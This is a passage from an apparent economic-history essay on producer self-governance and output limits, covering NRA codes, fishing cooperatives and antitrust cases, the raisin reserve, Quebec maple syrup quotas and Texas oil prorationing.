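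Some codes were also harder to enforce than others. In a separate study that Taylor and Klein cite, industries had more success in raising margins if their codes made firms file their prices in advance, a rule that was relatively easy to enforce. Differences in cost mattered too. Genesove and Mullin write that the macaroni code suited the many small, less efficient firms, and that larger firms with lower costs undercut it when the government failed to act.

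The Recovery Administration eventually tried to look tougher than it was. Its chief lawyer, Blackwell Smith, proposed "threats" and "tricks" against well-known offenders, and in March 1934 the agency called for 12 large firms to lose the Blue Eagle on a single day. Complaints still rose sharply in April and May. The agency's lawyers had been reluctant to sue because they feared that the courts would strike down the Act, and when they did sue, they looked for sympathetic judges. Among judges who ruled on the Act's constitutionality, 80 percent of Democrats upheld it and 71 percent of Republicans ruled against it.

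### The Schechter decision

The lawyers' fears came true on 27 May 1935, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. et al. v. United States*. The Schechter company slaughtered chickens in New York and sold them to local shops and butchers. Prosecutors accused it of breaking the city's live poultry code by ignoring the rules on wages and hours, selling an unfit chicken, and letting customers choose individual birds. They also accused it of filing some false reports on prices and sales and failing to file others.

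The Court ruled against the government on two grounds. First, Congress had given the President "virtually unfettered" discretion to make laws for the whole of industry, with no real standard to guide him. The Constitution did not allow Congress to hand over its lawmaking power in this way, and Congress could not give that power to trade associations either. Second, the chickens had finished their journey across state lines when they reached the slaughterhouse, so what the company did with them afterwards was local business that Congress had no power to regulate. An economic emergency did not change either conclusion.

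The codes had already lost most of their influence over firms a year before the ruling. But the Act had also exempted code members from antitrust law, and Taylor and Klein think some industries may have used this exemption to keep colluding after enforcement failed. The ruling also ended the exemption, and the government dropped the many cases still pending.

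## What happened to fishing associations that limited their own catch?

The sugar and cotton limits protected producers from low prices. A limit on fishing can also protect the fish, so fisheries are a good test of whether a self-governance body fares better when it might prevent real harm. From the late 1930s to the 1950s, courts ruled against one American fishing association after another and gave them no credit for conservation. But most of these associations restricted boats, prices or outsiders' access to buyers rather than the catch itself, so any benefit to the fish was indirect.

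### Monterey's list of boats

Monterey Sardine Industries, the Californian boat owners' cooperative, controlled its port through exclusive contracts with the canneries. In return, according to the federal judge Fee (1941) in *Manaka v. Monterey Sardine Industries*, the association "assigned" each cannery a list of named boats for the season, without promising that they would catch enough to keep the plant running. The canners therefore wanted as many boats as possible, while the owners wanted as few as possible, all of them their own. Fee wrote that the association openly aimed to reserve fishing for local owners as far as it could, assure each of them a profit and maintain the price. The judge described no ceiling on the catch, and a boat on the list could presumably land as much as its cannery would take.

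Frank Manaka, an American citizen of Japanese descent, signed a contract in February 1940 to fish for one of these canneries, the Del Mar Canning Company. An explosion disabled the first boat he chartered, and the government requisitioned the second. He reached Monterey with a third, the *Ocean Gift*, on 11 October, five days after the association and Del Mar had signed their list. Because he was not on it, he could not sell to Del Mar despite his contract. The cannery seems to have feared that the association would take away another of its boats if it pressed his case. Adding Manaka would have given Del Mar an eleventh boat while some members' boats sat idle. He sold one load of fish at a different plant, then returned to San Pedro to fish for the rest of the season.

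Manaka sued for triple damages, and the federal government brought its own case. The government's case led to a consent decree, an order that the defendants accepted without a trial or any admission (*United States of America v. Monterey Sardine Industries, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 1941). The decree barred the association from keeping non-members out of the market, making canneries buy only from its members, and fixing prices with groups of buyers.

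Two weeks later, on 20 October 1941, Fee ruled for Manaka. Fee reasoned that an association could not escape antitrust law by claiming to conserve an important food fish if no legislature had authorised its rules and no public authority controlled them. The judge pointed out that California already licensed and supervised the canneries to protect the supply.

By the time the court turned to damages, the United States was at war with Japan, and six of Manaka's crew were Japanese nationals who stood to share in the award. In *Manaka v. Monterey Sardine Industries, Inc*, Fee (1942) ruled that this did not bar the claim, but delayed the judgment until the government had a chance to control the proceeds.

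The Californian sardine fishery also collapsed. Adler reports that its catch fell from more than 500,000 tons a year at its peak in the 1930s to less than 20,000 by the early 1950s. He suggests that an association able to hold the local catch at a sustainable level might have saved the fishery. But he concedes that fishing might have exhausted the stock even if the association had survived, and that environmental changes might have made the collapse inevitable.

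The timing gives his suggestion only weak support. The heaviest fishing began before the 1941 rulings, so the rulings cannot have started it. The decree also let members keep limiting their own catch, though it forbade them to stop other people from selling the fish they left behind. A boat turned away from Monterey could work from another port, as Manaka's did, so a restriction at one port may have moved some of the fishing elsewhere without reducing it.

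### Shrimp in Mississippi, trip limits in Massachusetts

The Gulf Coast Shrimpers and Oystermans Association set minimum prices for its members' catch. According to the appeals judge Rives (1956), in *Gulf Coast Shrimpers and Oystermans Association v. United States*, practically all the commercial shrimp and oyster fishers in five Mississippi ports belonged to it, and they sold to about 22 packers and canners. Members originally set the minimums at a general meeting, but later gave the job to a committee of nine fishers, who could raise or lower prices during the season. The association could fine or suspend members who sold for less, and could take the proceeds of those sales.

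The association also forbade packers to buy from non-members, and its members boycotted packers who disobeyed. In July 1951 several hundred members picketed the docks at Pascagoula and used force to stop out-of-state crews from selling shrimp there.

The federal government prosecuted, and a jury convicted the association and several of its officers. On appeal they argued that the association was a labour union, which would have largely exempted it from antitrust law. Rives rejected this because many members owned and ran their own boats, and so were not the packers' employees. The association also relied on the Fishermen's Collective Marketing Act, a federal law that lets people in the fishing industry catch and market their products together. Rives held that the association went beyond any protection the Act gave when it tried to drive out everyone who did not trade at its prices.

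Yandle notes in *Antitrust and the commons* that the law allowed fishers' associations to set production quotas as well as prices. An association could lose the law's protection if it colluded with buyers or used boycotts to make buyers deal only with its members.

The association's minimum prices discouraged fishers from catching small shrimp early in the season, which gave the shrimp time to grow. Its rules do not look much like a catch limit, because packers had to buy every catch that a member offered them. But Adler cites a study by the economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap, who found that the minimum price was generally above the market price for small shrimp and generally no higher than the market price for large ones. Mississippi's shrimp sold for more than Louisiana's, which Adler attributes to their larger size. Years after the prosecution, government regulations also aimed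 to give shrimp time to grow.

The difference between small and large shrimp is the best evidence that the association did some good, because a group that only wanted more money would have had reason to raise both prices. The comparison with Louisiana is weaker evidence, since successful price-fixing would also have raised Mississippi's prices. It is also unclear why a high price for small shrimp discouraged anyone from catching them if packers had to buy whatever members landed. One possible answer is that the packers owned most of the larger boats and could have kept them in port until the shrimp were worth the minimum price.

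The Atlantic Fishermen's Union, whose members crewed most of the boats working out of Massachusetts, limited how much of each species a boat could land per trip. It also set minimum prices and made members sell through a salesroom it ran. Massachusetts sued, and the state's highest court held that the "direct and intentional limitation of total production" and the price fixing were unlawful, whether or not prices had become unreasonable. Federal prosecutors later pursued a union officer, Patrick McHugh, over similar restraints at New Bedford. They also won a conviction against Local 36, a union that about 75 percent of southern California's fishers had joined. The indictment alleged that crews would have landed much more fish without the union's restrictions.

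These cases fit Adler's complaint better than Monterey does. The courts counted a smaller catch as part of the harm and did not consider whether it might leave more fish for later years.

### Should courts have tolerated "conservation cartels"?

Adler calls these associations "conservation cartels" and argues that prosecuting them removed a promising way to manage fisheries. Much of the argument rests on governments' poor record of managing fisheries. When officials shorten a season, crews race to catch as much as they can before it closes, and owners buy more boats and gear than they need. If officials limit licences instead, each holder can still fish harder. Fishers who expect the rules to change have little reason to accept a smaller catch now.

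An association's members have more reason to limit their catch if they expect to catch the remaining fish later, which depends on keeping outsiders away. Adler therefore sees exclusive contracts and minimum prices as ways to maintain a catch limit. A court that strikes down those contracts or prices may end the limit too, even if it never orders fishers to catch more.

The courts in these cases treated price-fixing as illegal in itself, so an association could not defend itself by showing that its rules did more good than harm. In Adler's view, fishers who could not organise openly could only ask the government to regulate them, rely on an informal understanding that they dared not write down, or catch what they could before the stock collapsed. Adler would rather have courts weigh each agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Yandle goes further and asks for an exemption from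 antitrust law, arguing that the losses from overfishing are real while the harm from a fishers' monopoly is speculative and probably short-lived.

One objection to these associations is that they fixed prices and shut out rivals. Manaka lost most of a season at Monterey, and the crews at Pascagoula faced force. Adler accepts that excluded fishers suffer, but thinks the long-term gain from saving a fishery can outweigh that harm.

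It is harder to show that the associations' limits would have saved the fish. No association appears to have estimated how large a catch the stock could sustain. As the four-firm example showed, the total output that earns members the most does not indicate how large the hazard is. If members limit their catch to keep the price high, they may also abandon the limit once demand weakens, whatever state the stock is in.

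Judge Fee, quoting a colleague's earlier decision against a fishermen's union, warned that if the law allowed an exclusive arrangement for fish, it could allow one for milk or meat. This misses part of Adler's point, because dairies, unlike fishermen, do not draw on a shared wild stock. But courts do need some way to tell whether an industry needs a limit or merely wants one.

Yandle suggests looking at how much of the market a group supplies. A group that supplies only a small part cannot raise the price by selling less, so it gains nothing by restricting output further than the resource requires. The Mississippi association might pass this test for large shrimp, which sold at roughly the market price. The Monterey association seems less likely to pass, because Fee found that it had effective monopoly control over the sardines landed there and that fishers in the area had no other practical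 market for large quantities of fresh fish.

The remaining dispute is mostly over who may exclude outsiders. The law as Rives applied it could allow fishers to limit their catch together, but not to force everyone else to join them or leave. Adler is right that this makes restraint unattractive in an open fishery. However, a government can close the fishery to outsiders. Fishers then don't need boycotts or exclusive contracts, and a public agency can set the total catch. Several later cooperatives worked under these conditions, although one of them still ended in court.

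### The Chignik cooperative

At Chignik, on the northwest coast of the Gulf of Alaska, outsiders could not freely enter the commercial salmon fishery because the state had required a permit since 1974. About 101 permit holders were active in 2002. The state also managed fishing so that enough salmon escaped upriver to spawn. *Grunert v. State* (Eastaugh, 2005) attributes the fishers' trouble to competition from farmed salmon, which had driven prices down sharply. The local fishers went on strike against two processors, and three members of their association then proposed a cooperative, arguing that Chignik had too many boats and that racing for fish kept quality low.

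The Alaska Board of Fisheries adopted a version of the plan. Any 51 or more permit holders could apply each year to fish as a group, and could agree among themselves to use fewer boats. The cooperative received 0.9 percent of the available sockeye salmon per member if fewer than 85 percent of permit holders joined, and a full equal share per member if 85 percent or more did. The rest went to an open fishery, where everyone else competed as before. State officials could open the two fisheries at different times and places to achieve the split.

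In 2002, 77 permit holders joined the association, and 18 boats fished for all of them. The members got 69.3 percent of the salmon allocation, which left 30.7 percent for the 24 or so permit holders who stayed out. Those outside averaged about 1.28 percent each, 42 percent more than a member's allocation. If nine more people had joined, the average for those still outside would have dropped to 0.99 percent.

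Two of the people who stayed out, Michael Grunert and Dean Anderson, sued in April 2002, even though the arrangement sounds generous to them. Both were among Chignik's higher earners. An invented example with the real numbers of boats and members suggests why they might have objected. Suppose that before the cooperative, each of the 24 best fishers caught 1.6 percent of the salmon and each of the other 77 caught 0.8 percent. Suppose also that running a boat for a season costs 0.5 percent of the harvest's value. The figures below are all percentages of that value.

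| | Catch before | Profit before | Catch or allocation after | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 24 who stay out | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| Each of the 77 who join | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| All 101 together | 100 | 49.5 | 100 | 79 |

The fleet as a whole gains 29.5, the cost of the 59 boats that no longer fish, but each of the best fishers loses about 0.3. Joining the cooperative would not help them, because a member earns about the same as someone who stays out. The cooperative could have avoided the conflict by leaving these 24 fishers the 38.4 percent of the catch they used to take, and its members' profits would still have more than doubled. The example leaves out other effects, such as less crowded fishing grounds or better prices for fresher fish, so it shows only that a reform can save a lot of money and still give skilled fishers good reason to fight it.

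The choice fishers made at Chignik fits this pattern. In *Reforming Fisheries*, Deacon, Parker and Costello (2013) treated the scheme as a policy experiment, because one group fished cooperatively while the other competed for the same kind of salmon under the same permit system. They modelled who would join and how each group would fish, then compared the predictions with data from the fishery. As predicted, the cooperative attracted the least skilled fishers. A simple comparison of members with independents would therefore mix the effect of cooperation with an existing difference in skill. A practical advantage of the scheme over individual quotas was that the state didn't have to work out a detailed share for every fisher.

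A lower court upheld the regulation, but the Alaska Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005, without relying on antitrust law. The court accepted that helping the fishery survive economically was a proper aim, although any benefit to conservation was minor. But state law allowed the board to divide fish only among different fisheries. The cooperative and its rivals used the same gear in the same area to catch the same fish, so the court held that they belonged to one fishery, which the board could not split.

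By the time of the appeal, the cooperative could use some different gear, so Eastaugh also considered the purpose of the permit law. Before Alaska became a state, large operators of fleets and fish traps had dominated its salmon fishing. Alaskans banned the traps and wrote a right of common use into their constitution. They had to amend it in 1972 before the state could limit entry. The legislature then gave permits to individuals who had held gear licences and fished in person. Eastaugh concluded that a scheme in which 18 boats fished for 77 permit holders was fundamentally at odds with that law.

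The board tried again that year with an emergency regulation. It kept the cooperative but required each member to make at least ten deliveries of fish in the season, as the Alaska Supreme Court later described. This would have answered part of the objection but reduced the savings from leaving boats ashore. A lower court judge, William Morse, ruled that the board still needed the legislature's permission. The Alaska Department of Law announced on 3 June that the cooperative could continue until the end of the season (*Alaska Supreme Court Grants State's Request for Stay Involving 2005 Cooperative Fishery*, 2005). In February 2006 the Supreme Court ruled against the board a second time.

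Justice Carpeneti dissented in both cases, arguing in *State, Alaska Board of Fisheries v. Grunert* that the majority had misread the law and shown too little respect for the board's expertise. The dispute mattered little for conservation, because the regulation ranked the cooperative's allocation below the state's spawning and harvest targets. The number of fish left to spawn therefore did not depend on who caught the rest.

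### Pollock, and other catches under a public limit

Unlike the Chignik cooperative, the Bering Sea pollock fleet had legislation authorising its arrangements. In *Fisheries Self-governance*, a survey for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Townsend and Shotton trace the idea to four firms that caught and processed Pacific whiting at sea and divided their quota among themselves. Pollock companies wanted to do the same, but decisions by the regional fishery council initially delayed them. Congress then set the terms for pollock cooperatives in the American Fisheries Act.

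The companies signed contracts that set each company's share of the catch within four parts of the fleet. One part was ships that processed their own catch. Boats in the other three delivered to those ships, to floating factories called motherships, or to plants on shore. The government had banned new individual transferable quota programmes from 1996 to 2002, so cooperatives gave American companies another way to get much the same result.

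Once a ship had a guaranteed share, its crew could slow down and waste less of each fish. Among the pollock ships that processed their own catch, the proportion of the fish that became saleable product rose from 19 to 30 percent, so the same catch yielded 58 percent more food. The fleet could have caught about a third less pollock and still supplied buyers with as much. In the whiting fleet, the proportion rose from 17 to 24 percent. New equipment or changes in what buyers wanted may also have contributed, but Townsend and Shotton attribute much of the improvement to the slower fishing.

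These cooperatives divided a total catch that someone else had set. Adler observes that antitrust law is more tolerant of such agreements, probably because members can't make fish scarcer by agreeing who will catch them. The pollock companies' success is therefore weak evidence that the Monterey owners would have chosen a good total for themselves. It does show that competitors can divide a limited catch without leaving buyers worse off.

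Small groups have limited their catch with less formality. In Yaquina Bay, a herring fishery with only ten permits, the holders agreed to share the catch equally and fish when the roe was at its best. Nine of them later formed a non-profit company and bought out the tenth. The Chignik cooperative could not easily have copied them, because satisfying two dozen people is much harder than buying out one. Four tilefish crews in Montauk, New York, made a similar agreement, which cut their costs and let them supply the market steadily. Townsend and Shotton suspect that other American groups keep quiet about such agreements because individual fishing quotas are unpopular there. Quiet agreements of this kind would resemble the informal understanding that Adler expected antitrust law to encourage.

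Some fishers have limited their own catch before a government required it. A federation of fishing cooperatives in Akita, Japan, stopped fishing for sandfish for three years to rebuild the stock, while the prefecture bought back licences. When fishing resumed, the cooperatives accepted a government limit and divided it among twelve local associations. In British Columbia, a group of 100 red sea urchin harvesters voluntarily kept to individual quotas for two years while the government was reluctant to impose them. The government later made the quotas official and left the harvesters' association in charge of checking landings.

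Townsend and Shotton also count the Bay of Fundy herring fishery, on Canada's Atlantic coast, among those that the Canadian industry has helped to govern. Canada's fisheries department has apparently followed an informal rule of backing a plan that two-thirds of an industry supports. In some fisheries it has made harvesters use their association's monitoring service, so in practice they have had to join and pay dues, though some have gone to court over this. But the fisheries minister has wide discretion, and a later minister can revoke the fishers' rights or let in more boats.

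## What does government backing add, and how do dissenters fight it?

The fishing associations relied on boycotts and exclusive contracts to keep outsiders away, and courts ruled against both. A law can bind outsiders directly. Suppose a fifth firm has joined the four-firm example as an outsider, and a law then limits total output to 40 and gives each of the five firms a quota of 8. The table shows this case and what happens if a court later exempts the fifth firm or strikes down the limit for everyone.

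| Situation | Output of each of the four | Output of the fifth | Price | Profit of each of the four | Profit of the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth firm is an outsider | 10 | 20 | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| Law binds all five | 8 | 8 | 60 | 320 | 320 |
| Court exempts only the fifth | 8 | 24 | 44 | 192 | 576 |
| Court ends the limit | 13.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 178 | 178 |

The law raises each member's profit by 120 but lowers the fifth firm's by 80, so the fifth firm has a reason to resist. It would gain most from an exemption for itself alone. If its lawsuit ended the limit for everyone, it would earn much less than it did with a quota. But a dissenter can't always choose between these results, because an argument for exempting one producer will often apply to the others too.

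Government backing also lets a body punish members with fines that courts will enforce, a more believable threat than a price war. And it can shield members from antitrust suits. American courts have accepted this for limits imposed by a US state since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about Californian raisins.

Government backing also gives a body's opponents new ways to attack it. A private cartel needs little more than its members' consent and some secrecy, but a government-backed body needs a valid law, officials who will enforce it and politicians who will keep it in force. The National Recovery Administration's codes had all three in 1933 but had lost them by 1935.

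### The raisin reserve

California's raisin growers worked under a marketing order much like the peach growers' order, but it was federal and rested on a 1937 Act of Congress. The Secretary of Agriculture appoints the members of the Raisin Administrative Committee from industry nominees. Most are growers, and most of the rest are handlers, the firms that pack and sell the crop.

In some years the committee made growers surrender part of their crop. The Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) describes the process. A grower shipped raisins to a handler, who set aside the reserve share and paid the grower only for the rest. The committee then owned the reserve raisins and could sell them to exporters or foreign governments, donate them, or release them to growers who agreed to produce less. It spent most of the proceeds on subsidies for handlers who exported, and growers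 were entitled to whatever was left.

The raisin reserve took 47 percent of the crop in 2002–03 and 30 percent in 2003–04. Growers' share of the proceeds was less than the cost of growing the reserve raisins in the first year, and they received no proceeds in the second.

Growers could still earn more if the reserve raised the price enough. A grower who gives up 47 percent of a crop without payment needs the price of the remaining 53 percent to rise by 89 percent to earn as much as before. With a 30 percent reserve, the price needs to rise by 43 percent. A grower who surrenders nothing earns more from any price rise.

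Marvin and Laura Horne and their family handed over no raisins to the reserve. They grew raisins and also handled other growers' crops, paying those growers for all their raisins, including the reserve share. The Hornes claimed that a business arrangement let them avoid the programme, according to *Justices Side With Raisin Farmers on Property Case* (Liptak, 2015). One morning in 2002 the government sent trucks to collect the raisins, and the Hornes refused to let them in. The government fined them $483,843.53, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a civil penalty of just over $200,000.

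A fine equal to the value of the raisins only cancels the gain from refusing, so the deterrent was the extra $200,000. On these figures, refusing would be profitable only if the chance of having to pay both sums was below about 70 percent. Since the Hornes could hardly escape notice, their hope of avoiding the payments was to win in court.

They relied on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. An appeals court ruled against them, reasoning that growers kept an interest in the proceeds and that anyone who disliked the reserve could plant a different crop. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 22 June 2015. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the committee took ownership of actual raisins, so this was a taking even if growers might later get some money back.

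The government also could not defend the reserve as a condition of permission to sell raisins. The Court had once let regulators make pesticide companies disclose safety data before selling their products, but Roberts thought this was hardly comparable because raisins are not dangerous. He also found that an older case, in which Maryland took a tenth of oyster packers' shells, did not apply because the oysters had belonged to the state. A government may therefore have more freedom to claim part of a catch from public waters than part of a farmer's crop.

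Morrison (2015) explains in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* that eight of the nine justices agreed that the raisin reserve was a taking, but they split over what should follow. Justice Breyer and two others wanted a lower court to determine whether the reserve had raised the price of the growers' other raisins and subtract that gain from any compensation. If the gain was large enough, the Hornes had lost nothing and would still owe the fine. The government thought growers had probably gained more than they lost. The majority refused to do this calculation and cancelled both the fine and the penalty.

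The ruling left the government considerable room to limit output. Roberts acknowledged that a production limit could cost a grower as much as a seizure, but held that the Constitution treats the two differently. Even the Hornes conceded that the government could forbid the sale of raisins without automatically owing compensation. So the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) could have tried to replace the reserve with sales quotas, or paid growers for the raisins it took.

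USDA did neither, and in July 2015 it told the committee that it would not authorise the reserve for the foreseeable future. It later proposed removing the power to limit volume from the order, a change that was not among the committee's own proposals (USDA, 2017). More than 90 percent of the growers who voted in December 2017 agreed. USDA's *Raisins Produced From Grapes Grown in California* (2018) suggests why so few objected. The committee had stopped using the reserve before the Hornes won their case, and had not used it since 2010. The area of bearing vines had also fallen by about a third since 2000–01, which had brought supply closer to demand.

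The growers also agreed to vote every six years on whether to keep the order. They rejected one amendment by 93 percent, apparently USDA's plan to limit how long committee members could serve.

The committee can still recommend quality standards and pay for research and promotion, but it can no longer hold raisins off the market. It has trouble filling its seats. From April 2019 to June 2023, an average of 33 of its 47 members attended meetings. USDA's *Raisins Produced from Grapes Grown in California* (2025) attributes the trouble largely to the loss of the power to limit volume and to the decline of the industry, which shrank from about 3,500 growers in 2000–01 to 1,500 in 2022–23.

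USDA therefore asked growers to vote in January 2026 on a 21-member committee. Under this plan, the Raisin Bargaining Association, which negotiates prices for growers, would lose its reserved seat, and Sun-Maid, a large growers' cooperative, would hold eight seats. Objectors said Sun-Maid would control half the committee, but USDA put its share of the seats at 38 percent, in line with its share of the crop. USDA also argued that the bargaining association no longer needed a reserved seat because the committee couldn't influence prices.

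### Maple syrup in Quebec

Quebec Maple Syrup Producers (QMSP), a body with an elected board, still limits output. *The Quota*, from the body's guide for producers, records that delegates voted unanimously in 2003 for quotas, which took effect in the 2004 season. A provincial agency, the Régie des marchés agricoles et alimentaires du Québec, has to approve the rules and approved a new version in September 2021. Each February, quota holders receive a certificate showing how much they may produce in the coming season.

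Some producers dissented even though the delegates were unanimous. The best-known, Angèle Grenier, sold syrup directly to a buyer in neighbouring New Brunswick and argued that a provincial body could not control sales outside the province. Quebec's courts ruled against her, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms does not protect property as the Fifth Amendment does, so Quebec's dissenters had no direct equivalent of the Hornes' argument.

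The province also gives producers a reason to stay in the system. It offers insurance against frost, heavy rain, excessive heat and exceptional snow, but only for syrup from producers who hold a QMSP quota, according to La Financière agricole du Québec's *Coverage Summary* (2026). Refusing this insurance to a dissenter costs less than sending trucks and doesn't need a court's prior approval.

QMSP also has a strategic reserve. The raisin committee disposed of its reserve where it would not compete with growers' other sales, whereas QMSP stores syrup after good harvests and sells it when demand exceeds production. CTV News' *Inside the world's maple syrup strategic reserve* describes tens of thousands of barrels, all already sold. This kind of reserve keeps prices up when harvests are good but keeps them down when harvests are bad, so buyers have less reason to attack it.

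QMSP cannot bind producers in Vermont or New Brunswick, but Quebec makes 72 percent of the world's maple syrup, by the producers' own estimate. If Quebec cut its output by a tenth, everyone else would have to expand by about 26 percent to make up the difference. They could probably do so, since maple woods can take more taps (the spouts that drain sap from the trees), but not in one season.

QMSP has responded to this competition by allowing more production. Sarnia News Today's *Quebec Maple Syrup Industry Planning Major Expansion* (2016) reported a plan for 5 million new taps, which the body's president said would reinforce Quebec's lead. In 2025 QMSP announced another 7 million taps, enough to add about an eighth to the 55.5 million then in use. The Maple News reported that these would go to new businesses and to existing producers who wanted to expand, and had to be in production within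 three years.

Unlike California's peach growers, Quebec's producers need permission to expand, so their industry body can avoid paying for capacity that nobody needs. It can also offer a share of any growth to newcomers, who might otherwise become outsiders.

The risk is that the body allows too little output. International demand rose by 19 percent in the year to March 2026, and QMSP had to draw on its reserve to meet it, according to Global News (2026). The reserve was already below capacity in 2025, even though Statistics Canada's *Maple products, 2025* (2025) ranks that year's Canadian harvest as the second largest on record. When stocks run down after a harvest that large, the quotas have probably been too tight. Tight quotas benefit producers elsewhere, and the American crop of 2025 was also the second largest ever.

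In 2026 Quebec's producers made 229.5 million pounds of syrup, up from 224.9 million the year before. Gregg (2026), in *Quebec looks at a near record harvest and record sales*, reported that sales were still climbing when delegates met in May, and that they worried mainly about access to forest land and government policy, both of which concern politicians more than rival producers.

### Oil in Texas

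Texas voters elect the three members of the Railroad Commission of Texas, so it is not strictly a self-governance body, but its limits began with a private agreement. In 1927 the companies in one oilfield, Yates, agreed to limit production and divide the permitted output among themselves, and the commission approved, according to the New Mexico Oil Conservation Division's *History of Proration*. The commission soon issued orders of its own, a practice the industry calls prorationing. In August 1930 it limited the whole state to 750,000 barrels a day.

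Oil producers had both motives described earlier. They wanted a higher price, and they shared a resource they could ruin. Under an American doctrine called the rule of capture, oil belonged to whoever brought it to the surface, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's land. Each owner therefore pumped as fast as possible, and the field lost the natural pressure that pushes oil up the wells.

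In October 1930, two months after the statewide order, drillers discovered the East Texas field. By August 1931, that field alone was producing more than a million barrels a day. The price fell as low as two cents a barrel, while production cost about 80 cents a barrel, according to the Texas State Library's *The Oil Wars*.

The Texas Railroad Commission ordered cuts in oil production in July 1931. An operator sued, and a federal judge ruled in *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission* that Texas law let the commission limit production only to prevent physical waste, not to support prices. Since the same cut would do both, the commission's authority depended on how it justified its orders. The legislature responded in August with a law that strengthened the commission's powers against physical waste but still barred it from setting limits by market demand.

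Three days later, 1,200 producers met in Tyler and voted unanimously to ask Governor Ross Sterling for martial law. Sterling declared a "state of insurrection" in four counties and sent 1,100 National Guard soldiers, who shut down the field by noon the next day. Many small producers suspected that the large companies were behind the shutdown. Sterling had been president of Humble, one of the largest oil companies in the state, and Jacob Wolters, who commanded the troops, also represented the Texas Company, later Texaco. Some independents called the governor's conservation policy "organized thievery", according to the Texas Observer's *Background of the Oil Majors' Texas Power* (1959).

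In September the commission let the field reopen with a limit of 400,000 barrels a day in total and 225 for each well. The price jumped to 85 cents. The limit per well ignored how much land an owner had and how much a well could produce, so it rewarded owners for drilling more wells. In October an injunction against the commission led Sterling to take direct control of the field's output under martial law, and before the end of the year the limit per well was down to 100 barrels, according to *Petroleum Developments in Texas during 1931*. Even at that rate, the 9,300 wells in the field by the end of 1932 could have produced 930,000 barrels a day.

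Some operators ignored the limits and smuggled the extra "hot oil" out of the state, and many of the commission's investigators took bribes to ignore the smuggling. Other operators sued. In February 1932 a federal court ruled that Sterling had no right to impose martial law, and the soldiers had to stop enforcing the limits. Inspectors who went to the wells without soldiers met operators armed with shotguns. Over the year, court injunctions suspended all 19 of the commission's prorationing orders, the Texas State Library reports.

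Like the fifth firm with its exemption, an operator with an injunction did very well as long as the others held back. Once everyone could ignore the limits, the price collapsed and an injunction was worth very little. In June 1932, 90 percent of East Texas operators signed a request to bring prorationing back. That November the legislature passed the Market Demand Act, which let the commission set limits by market demand. The commission's new orders took acreage and well capacity into account, and the price rose from 10 cents to 85.

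The recovery did not last, as operators won more injunctions and shipped more hot oil, and by May 1933 the price was down to four cents. Saboteurs dynamited one pipeline three times in one month. According to the Texas State Library, a bill to take oil regulation away from the commission failed only after some of its supporters got drunk and beat a state senator badly enough to put him in hospital.

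Texas could not stop hot oil, which was oil produced above the state's limit, once it had crossed the state line. In 1933 Congress let the President ban interstate shipments of such oil. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1935 because Congress had given the President too little guidance, as Georgia State University's *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* explains. Within weeks Congress passed a replacement, the *Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935*, which became law on 22 February and again closed interstate trade to illegally produced oil. The act was due to expire in June 1937, so its supporters had to ask Congress for a permanent version.

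The historian Ellen Wald calls the commission's efforts futile without regulation of trade between states. That may be slightly too strong, since prices twice rose to 85 cents before the Connally Act, though both times they fell again within months.

For the next few decades, the commissioners cut production when stocks of oil rose and allowed more when stocks fell, according to the Texas Observer (2008). Courts continued to supervise how the commissioners divided the total. In 1961 the Texas Supreme Court threw out a formula that allotted one gas field's production one-third by well and two-thirds by acreage. The formula had let a 0.3-acre tract produce over 200 times as much gas, evidently per acre, as its 230-acre neighbour.

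Texas supplied 35 to 45 percent of the country's oil until the 1970s, according to the Texas State Library's *The Power Years*. That is a much smaller share than Quebec has in syrup. If Texas supplied 40 percent and cut its output by a tenth, other producers could replace the lost oil by expanding less than 7 percent. Foreign producers took advantage. According to RootsWeb's *Oil & Natural Gas Industry*, American demand rose by 7.6 percent in 1955 while imports rose by 17.2 percent, and the commission halved Texas's allowable production when demand fell in 1957 and 1958.

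At the lowest point in the 1960s, the commission let wells run for only eight or nine days a month. The wells averaged about 15 barrels a day, although many could have produced hundreds. Economists condemned this as a waste of resources. In a reply discussed in The Texas Observer (1982), the writer Prindle argued that oil in the ground was worth whatever it cost to keep available. The idle wells proved useful in 1967, when a crisis in the Middle East threatened supplies and the commission raised the state's limit to a new high.

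Demand eventually used up the idle capacity. On 16 March 1972 the Railroad Commission of Texas set the allowable factor at 100 percent, which let most wells produce as much as they could without damaging the field, according to its *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979*. It still restricted the old East Texas field while it considered what to do there. When Arab countries stopped selling oil to the United States in October 1973, Texas had no spare capacity. The commission lowered the factor to 99 percent in November 1976, mainly as a message to the federal government about energy policy.

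The commission kept its legal power to limit production, and in the spring of 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic cut demand for oil, the producers Pioneer and Parsley asked it to do so again. Commissioner Ryan Sitton proposed cutting Texas output by a million barrels a day. Every company that produced more than 1,000 barrels a day would have had to cut output by 20 percent from its late-2019 level, according to Hunton's *Railroad Commission of Texas Delays Vote on Oil Production Cuts* (2020). But Sitton made the plan conditional on cuts of another 4 million barrels a day elsewhere, including by OPEC+, a group of oil-exporting countries, S&P Global (2020) reported. Without those cuts, other producers would have taken the sales that Texas gave up.

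Many companies and trade groups opposed prorating oil production in Texas, while others strongly supported it (Marfa Public Radio, 2020). The commissioners were also unsure of the law after so many years without prorating. Commissioner Christi Craddick wanted the state's Attorney General to advise whether an order could cover the whole state or had to be made field by field, and whether it could exempt small operators (McGinnis Lochridge, *Railroad Commission of Texas Decision on Prorating Oil Production*).

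On 5 May, Craddick and Chairman Wayne Christian voted to dismiss the request, and Sitton voted against. The commissioners never voted on the limits themselves, because Sitton could see he lacked support, according to the lawyers Sigler and Shelton (2020). Sitton complained that "politics beats data", according to the Texas Tribune's *Texas agency won't cut oil production despite cratering prices* (2020).

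### Why the results differed

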